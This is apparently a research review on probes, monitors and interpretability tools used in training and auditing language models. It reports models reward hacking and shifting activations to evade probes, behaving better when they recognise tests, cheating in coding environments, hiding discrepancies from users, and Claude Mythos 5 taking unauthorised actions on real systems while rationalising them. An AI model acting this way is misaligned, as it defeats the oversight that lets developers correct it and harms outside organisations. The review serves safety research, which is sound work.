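| Level | Monitor | What it means if no lower level works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The original probe | Not applicable |
| 2 | A new linear probe at the same layer | The concept has moved to another direction |
| 3 | A nonlinear probe at the same layer | The concept is present but not along a line |
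| 4 | A probe at another layer | The concept is readable elsewhere in the model |
| 5 | A separate model that reads the text | Nobody has shown that the trained model represents the concept readably |

Level 2 was enough in most settings. It also worked for sycophancy. Fel and colleagues used a reliance penalty while training OLMo models of up to 32 billion parameters on pairs of better and worse answers. This training normally increases sycophancy, even though a language model judged that fewer than 1% of the pairs contained any. Filtering the data hardly helped, but the penalty prevented the increase while keeping most of the training's benefits. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the original probe's AUROC fell from 0.981 to 0.931, while a new linear probe had a perfect AUROC.

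The exceptions came from image classifiers. After training with some penalties, even a nonlinear probe couldn't detect a picture's background, so the model had probably stopped representing it at that layer. In another case, a new linear probe scored 0.59 and a nonlinear one scored above 0.98.

These recoveries relied on labelled examples, and the cheating and harmfulness experiments tested probes on text the trained model hadn't written. The results show that the model still distinguishes known kinds of cheating or harm, but not that a new probe would detect a kind that first appeared during training.

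Libon and colleagues had earlier let gradients pass through the probe's score but kept refitting the probe as the model changed (*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, 2026). When they froze the probe instead, the penalty fell to zero while the models continued to give harmful answers. With refitted probes, harmful answers became much rarer, and Qwen3-14B's score on a test of honesty under pressure rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe. New linear probes could still detect both properties. The harmlessness result was less clear, because the models rarely refused outright and often produced disrupted text instead. Fel and colleagues found that refitting the probe during training didn't keep the original probe working, so the title's claim about monitorability holds at level 2 (a new probe works) but not at level 1 (the original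 probe still works).

### Probes in reinforcement learning

Training can undermine a probe even when no gradients pass through it. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda trained Qwen3-4B on three tasks with loopholes: programming, medical questions and short biographies. They reduced the reward whenever a probe or a language model flagged a response. In most of the programming runs, the model still learned to hack. Its activations also shifted in a way that lowered the probe's scores, mostly after hacking had become common.

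A monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it would work. Simulated monitors, made by randomly flipping correct labels so that 70% or 90% stayed right, did at least as well as real monitors with similar or higher accuracy. Real monitors make the same mistakes repeatedly, and training can exploit that pattern, which random errors lack.

Weak or rare penalties failed to stop hacking, while stronger ones stopped it more often but tended to shift the activations more. Discarding flagged responses instead of penalising them prevented the shift, though some runs still hacked. Easier training problems also reduced hacking. Without any monitor, 60% of runs learned to hack on the easiest set of programming problems, compared with all runs on the hardest.

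On the medical task, the researchers combined a more sensitive probe threshold, easier problems and discarding. Sycophantic answers fell by 22 percentage points compared with unmonitored training, to the level of a model trained without the loophole. On biographies, a similar combination reduced invented facts by only 9 points, while an improved language-model monitor almost eliminated them.

A probe may become less reliable during a training run even if the model doesn't hack. A probe fitted to hacks from three earlier runs suppressed hacking in seven new ones, but activations shifted about as much as they had with the ordinary probe. Developers therefore need to test the probe even when the model behaves well.

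### The dispute over training on internals

In 2025, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". A forum post, *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique*, explains the objection by analogy with natural selection. Training removes the bad behaviours that the tools detect but keeps producing new ones, so after many rounds the bad behaviours that remain are those the tools miss. Developers could then no longer use the tools to check whether the training had worked.

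In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda (2026) replies that this is a normal area of safety research. He doesn't know whether using the technique on frontier models would be beneficial overall, but thinks it would clearly be a mistake not to find out. Libon and colleagues add that training on outputs alone is also dangerous, because a model can learn to produce answers that only look aligned. The sycophancy experiment supports this point, since the individual examples contained almost nothing to filter out.

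Developers also don't remove the selection pressure by leaving probe penalties out of training. Fel and colleagues point out that developers who adjust the rewards after observing hacks are indirectly training against their monitors. Developers also do this if they keep changing a training run until a probe stops raising alerts.

The experiments support using the technique only if developers keep gradients out of the probe score, limit the length of training, test both the original probe and newly fitted ones, and judge behaviour separately. After 400 updates with gradients passing through the score, one original harmfulness probe had an AUROC of 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones. Even with a frozen scoring model, long training eventually produced moralising passages and repeated refusals that scored as harmless. The forum post also proposes requiring companies to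 evaluate and publish the version of the model from before it was trained on the tools. That would provide a comparison unaffected by this training, but evaluating the earlier version can't reveal problems that later training introduces.

Researchers can train a new probe to recover a concept they know how to label, but the main disagreement is about misbehaviour they haven't recognised and so have no labels for. The experiments also used models of at most 32 billion parameters, and Fel and colleagues call it an open question whether their results hold for frontier models and training runs.

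### Models that keep learning after release

Developers can revalidate a probe after each update if updates are occasional. Continual learning, in which a model's weights change while people use it, would remove this opportunity. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant that learns whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Some users object, often for legitimate reasons, when it refuses a request. If the assistant learns from their satisfaction, it could gradually refuse fewer requests, even if nobody attacks it. After six months, the weights covered by the original safety evaluation would no longer be in use.

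The initiative said in January 2026 that continual learning at scale had not yet reached frontier models, and that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI freeze a model's weights before release and change them only in separate updates. A chatbot that remembers a user's name retrieves it from stored text and adds it to the context, without changing the weights. Deleting that text removes its influence, but nobody knows how to reliably remove one harmful lesson from the weights. Stored text can still make an evaluation out of date if the evaluators tested the model with an empty memory.

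The initiative suggests logging what a model learns, limiting how far it may drift before a new evaluation, and checking after every batch of updates that the mechanisms behind refusal are still intact. The probe results suggest that the last two would be difficult. A limit on drift needs a measure that tracks safety, and the angle between directions does not track it. Checks on internal mechanisms would need frequent repair, since a single small adapter left about one in seven of Duan's probes below 0.70.

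### Does repeated modification select for hidden misalignment?

*Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* (Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal) examines a broader version of the natural-selection argument. Its Alignment Drift Hypothesis holds that an aligned system will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if developers select for alignment using fixed, unreliable measures. Developers correct the misalignment they detect, so undetected misalignment accumulates.

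If a detector stays fixed, making it more accurate delays widespread misalignment but doesn't prevent it. As a simplified example, suppose 1% of aligned systems become misaligned at each step, and developers catch 90% of these and replace them with aligned ones. The aligned share then shrinks by 0.1% per step, to 37% after 1,000 steps (0.999^1000). If developers catch 99%, the aligned share is still 90% after 1,000 steps, but it falls to 37% after 10,000.

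This calculation assumes that misalignment is permanent once developers have missed it. If 1% of the missed systems returned to alignment at each step, the aligned share in the first case would settle at 91%. The hypothesis therefore needs a reason why drift mostly goes one way. Clymer and colleagues identify three claims behind it:

- Many more settings of the weights produce a covertly misaligned model than an aligned one with similar performance.
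- Training can move from the aligned settings to the misaligned ones without passing through settings that perform worse.
- After enough training, a model tends to end up in the larger group, wherever it started.

They know of no direct tests of these claims, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safety training, as the hypothesis predicts. But DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had no training in honesty or harmlessness, mostly produced benign reasoning. Most known misalignment also resembles characters from the pretraining data or behaviour that training rewarded, rather than goals a model reached by accident.

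The second claim would fail if a model had to become less capable to escape detection. In a toy model of gradient descent, Clymer and colleagues found that the system stayed aligned when escaping detection would have reduced its capability enough. The puzzle experiment at Goodfire suggests that a model can escape a single fixed probe with little loss of capability, because the original probe failed while the model kept solving nearly every puzzle honestly. New linear probes still worked, however, and the hypothesis covers only fixed measures.

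Drift may also be too slow to matter. Clymer and colleagues simulated 10,000 agents that drifted at different rates. Fast drifters were more likely to be caught, so the population came to consist of slower ones, and the aligned share fell only logarithmically with the number of steps. The result depended on how many slow drifters there were at the start.

In a small experiment, fine-tuning Llama-3-70B-Instruct on ordinary instructions had little effect on how often it chose illegal, power-seeking actions. The rate in GPT-4o mini rose and then fell. The researchers conclude that the hypothesis will probably turn out to be wrong or unproblematic, but they consider it more plausible for future models that are better at hiding misalignment.

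## Use in the audits and investigations of released models

Most of the experiments so far used open models of modest size, often with a fault that researchers had planted. Developers have also begun to examine the internal computation of their own frontier models, where nobody knows in advance what is wrong. They do this mainly to check other evidence, such as a good score on a safety test or a chain of thought containing an innocent reason for a harmful action.

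### Good scores on tests the model recognised

In 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from December 2025, Nanda recounts that the model was 0% misaligned on these tests but was also far better than earlier models at recognising a test. It might have behaved well because it was aligned or because it recognised that it was being tested.

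Anthropic used model diffing to track this awareness and a simple form of steering to test whether it mattered. According to Nanda, the researchers compared the model's activations on prompts such as "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user", and subtracted the difference while the model ran. Sonnet then seemed to stop treating the scenarios as tests, so the researchers could measure its behaviour again.

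Suppose a model misbehaves in none of 200 scenarios, but in 12 when researchers subtract the test direction and in two when they subtract a random direction of the same length. The model's good behaviour in about ten of the 200 scenarios, or 5%, then depends on recognising the test, and the original score of zero was too optimistic. If the model still never misbehaves after the test direction is subtracted, researchers can trust the score more, provided the subtraction removed the model's awareness of the test. A direction computed from one pair of prompts also contains every other difference between them, so subtracting it might weaken the model's general suspicion or caution.

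### Natural language autoencoders

For the Sonnet analysis, someone had to suspect test awareness and build a direction for it. An auditor who doesn't yet know what to look for needs a more open-ended tool. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced one that describes activations in ordinary English.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives a single activation h, inserted into its prompt in place of a word, and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training minimises the average of

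‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, and its reward is higher the smaller the error.

The researchers measure success as the share of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

If activations lie an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean and the error is 0.15, the score is 0.7. Always guessing the mean would give a score of zero. The NLAs in the study scored 0.6 to 0.8.

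This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. The two models could develop a private code, and in some early runs the descriptions turned into garbled text while the reconstructions kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevented this by first training both models on summaries of texts written by Claude Opus 4.5, and by adding a penalty that helps keep the descriptions readable. To look for a hidden code, they paraphrased the finished descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

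The verbaliser's descriptions can be readable but false, because it is a full language model and may infer things that the activation doesn't contain. For one couplet about a rabbit, its description quoted a phrase, "Wearing my white jacket", that wasn't in the text. Such errors were common and did not become rarer with training. Claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more often true than those that didn't. These patterns were found in claims about the input text, which anyone can check. It is unknown whether they also hold for claims about what the model believes or intends.

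### How Anthropic checked the findings on Opus 4.6

Because of these errors, Anthropic's auditors treated NLA descriptions as hypotheses. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they investigated why early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In five such conversations, the eventual language appeared in the descriptions well before the model wrote a word of it, as if the model had classified the user as a foreign speaker. The auditors suspected faulty training data and found prompts that someone had translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language.

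In another case, Opus 4.6 used a deliberately broken calculator that returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied on its own result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributes to a particular output. The graph showed that both numbers influenced the model's answer, but its own result had more influence. The NLA descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers therefore concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive.

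The researchers could also test a description by editing it. In a toy experiment, the user asked for an odd number while the system prompt indicated a reward for even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two outputs. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, while steering with a random direction had less effect. The original behaviour was fragile and seems not to occur through Anthropic's public interface.

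Test awareness was harder to check, because nobody can directly observe what a model believes. In a scenario that gave Opus 4.6 a chance to blackmail an engineer, the model declined without mentioning a test, but one description read "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". To measure how common this was, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if any of their descriptions referred to a test. More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports rates of 16% on a test of destructive actions during coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark, but under 1% in real conversations.

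Random errors can't explain this gap. Each transcript gives 50 chances for an error, so a rate under 1% in real conversations means that fewer than about one description in 5,000 wrongly mentions a test, assuming errors are independent. But the verbaliser might make systematic errors on text that looks like a test. Some descriptions named SWE-bench, and the verbaliser could have produced that name from the format of the task even if the model under study had not identified the benchmark.

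Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to rule this out by rewriting test prompts to be more realistic. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11 evaluations, though some differences were within the margin of error. The same result would also occur if the verbaliser were guessing from the format. They also steered the model towards or away from test awareness, using a direction much like the one used on Sonnet 4.5, and measured awareness changed as expected. If the verbaliser was reading the steered activations, this result shows that it can detect the direction, but not that the unsteered model believed it was in a test. The researchers recommend using the rates only to compare conditions. In the blackmail scenario, the NLA found less awareness than the model openly expressed, because few of the sampled tokens came from the relevant passage.

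### The auditing benchmark

Success is easier to measure when researchers have planted the fault. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that, like the Llama model in the *Diff Mining* study, held 52 false beliefs about reward models. Earlier researchers had planted the beliefs with training documents and taught the model to secretly exploit most of them. An AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then had to discover the single motive behind the odd behaviour.

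Without access to the training data, the agent succeeded 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders trained on general text revealed individual quirks, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the motive that linked them. The NLA's training text did not include the planted documents, but the NLA started as a copy of the faulty model and so inherited some information about them.

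The improvement is large in relative terms, but most audits still failed. The NLA didn't help the agent find more of the quirks, and NLAs trained on a later layer didn't mention reward models. When the agent's search was limited to the pretraining data, which contained the planted documents, searching worked well and the NLA added nothing. Developers who can search their own data may therefore gain less from an NLA than an outside auditor would.

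NLAs also need a lot of computation. The verbaliser writes hundreds of tokens to describe one activation, so reading the activations at every token becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens. Developers therefore can't use NLAs to monitor whole training runs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues usually build NLAs from early post-training versions of a model. They report that NLAs seem to transfer to other versions, but they didn't study this carefully, so updating the model might make an NLA less reliable, as it can for a probe.

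### Internals in an incident investigation

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during cybersecurity exercises that were supposed to have no internet access but did because of a configuration error. In July, Anthropic had concluded from the models' chains of thought that they believed the real systems were part of a simulation. It withdrew that conclusion in the new assessment and said it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on its written reasoning alone.

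The assessment raised the most concern about Claude Mythos 5, mainly because of experiments on its behaviour. When separate copies of the model were shown the results of its actions one at a time and out of context, they judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly reached that judgement in its reasoning for only about 1% of its actions. Adding further signs that the internet was real made the model mention that possibility more often, but didn't significantly change what it did. A line stating outright that the system was on the public internet did deter it.

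Anthropic then used two tools to look for doubts that Mythos 5 hadn't written down. The first, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a given word. Where the model described its surroundings as simulated, activations resembled those before words such as "probably" at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. The second tool, NLA, produces descriptions. In 44 of the 234 actions (19%) where the model explicitly called the environment simulated, these descriptions indicated that it was real.

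The company says this evidence only weakly suggests that the model's statements differed from its internal state. The internet was real, so the activations would have contained information about real websites, and the verbaliser could have made its own inference from that information. Measuring how often the same signal appears in a convincing simulation would help distinguish between these explanations.

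The researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 about what it was doing. In 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) that called its actions harmless, NLA descriptions repeatedly indicated rationalisation, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". But the model was openly arguing that it could continue, so the phrase may only summarise its text. A second model gave a similar signal in 10 of 210 answers in which it carried on after saying that it wouldn't act against real targets. The researchers found no reliable signal in answers where it chose to stop. This is a useful control, but when a signal appears in only about 5% of answers, a small comparison group could easily show none by chance.

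Mythos 5's behavior also changed during the transcript. Soon after it committed to its plan, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in up to 88% of answers. The rate later fell almost to zero, then partly recovered after the system condensed the earlier context for the second time. A reminder about which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time if it came right before the next action, but 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier. These results come from answers and actions, so they don't show which activations changed, but they fit the evidence that a model's own earlier turns can keep it following the same plan.

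A new monitor that reads chains of thought would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that everything was simulated. Independent evidence from the model's internals would be valuable in such a case, but a tool that finds signals in 4–19% of cases and is too slow to read a long transcript in full can't yet provide it. Because of the incidents, Anthropic had already raised its estimate of alignment risk from "very low" to "low" in the Mythos 5.1 system card.

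### A test-awareness score in system cards

Anthropic now also reports scores based on internals when it releases a model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents two products built on the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards in Fable. For the system card, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of at least 6 for evaluation awareness means that the readings connect the model's awareness of a test to a specific choice it made. The forum user cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, compares the results:

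| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or higher |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

cheema objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changes the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. A model that suspects a test may become more careful. It may also become less careful, if it decides that nobody can get hurt. Without knowing which effect is larger, readers can't tell whether Mythos 5.2's test results are too good or too bad.

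An outside test of behaviour gives a partial answer. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the forum user peralice put the model in a programming environment designed to tempt it to cheat. Adding one line that described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut cheating from 34% to 7%. The same line had little effect on Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate fell from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative and covers one environment, and telling a model about a test isn't the same as letting it grow suspicious. But the test measures an effect on behaviour, unlike the score based on internals.

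### Full understanding or present problems

The Sonnet 4.5 case helped persuade some researchers to change their aims. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer models. The team now picks safety problems it can study on existing models, measures progress on concrete tasks, and tries the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading the chain of thought.

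Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, gives two main reasons. First, subtracting one difference in activations was useful on Sonnet 4.5, while years of ambitious reverse-engineering contributed nothing. Second, his team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and learned little as long as it judged them by how well they reconstructed activations. It learned more by testing them on practical tasks. They were good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses, but worse than probes and steering vectors when researchers already knew which concept they wanted. Nanda told Wiblin in an interview that the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead, because he sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking.

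Critics reply that practical measures of success will crowd out understanding. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that work on internals takes extra effort and still has to beat methods that don't use them, so the projects that survive are those that improved a score, whether or not anyone learned how the model works. It considers NLAs a failure in both usefulness and understanding, since nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a description, and the description may be invented. The auditing benchmark is evidence against the first criticism, because NLAs improved the score there. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge the second as a limitation.

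A commenter on the *Pragmatic Vision* post objects more generally that nobody can say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. Nanda allows some room for curiosity, but recommends checking after about two weeks whether it has led to something testable. Few of the projects that follow a model through training would fit that schedule.

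The cases from Anthropic give some support to both sides. Simple steering and imperfect descriptions were useful without a full account of the model. But the explanation for the language switching was in the training data, and Anthropic could not find a single root cause for the more serious problem in Mythos 5. It found biased reasoning in some reinforcement learning transcripts, but the rate didn't rise during training. Adding alignment training reduced the problem, which is what a pragmatist would want, but nobody knows how the tendency formed. Developmental interpretability aims to answer such questions, but its methods have so far done so only in much smaller models.

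### What outsiders could check

Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic studying its own models, often with other Claude models as judges. Outsiders can test the method, because Anthropic released the training code, along with trained NLAs for several open models. They can also reread the published Mythos 5 transcript, but they can't repeat the internal measurements on Claude without access to its activations.

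METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had narrower access before recent releases. METR (2026) could use Mythos 5.1 for ten business days with its reasoning visible, received benchmark results and answers to a questionnaire, and interviewed a member of staff. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) again relied on API access and information from Anthropic. Both evaluations concerned the models' ability to do AI research, so neither checked the findings about test awareness.

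Other reviewers worked only from documents. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on that report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but the reviewers say the company made no redactions and that their conclusions didn't change. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, assessed how transparent and verifiable the company's reporting was, without testing the models.

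Outsiders can still discover serious behaviour on their own. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI observed Mythos 5 taking unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 test runs. For the four earlier incidents, Anthropic signed an agreement that gives METR at least eight weeks of wide access to transcripts and to employees who are allowed to share confidential information. To check the findings about the models' internal computation, METR would also need the models' activations and the NLAs that Anthropic used to read them.
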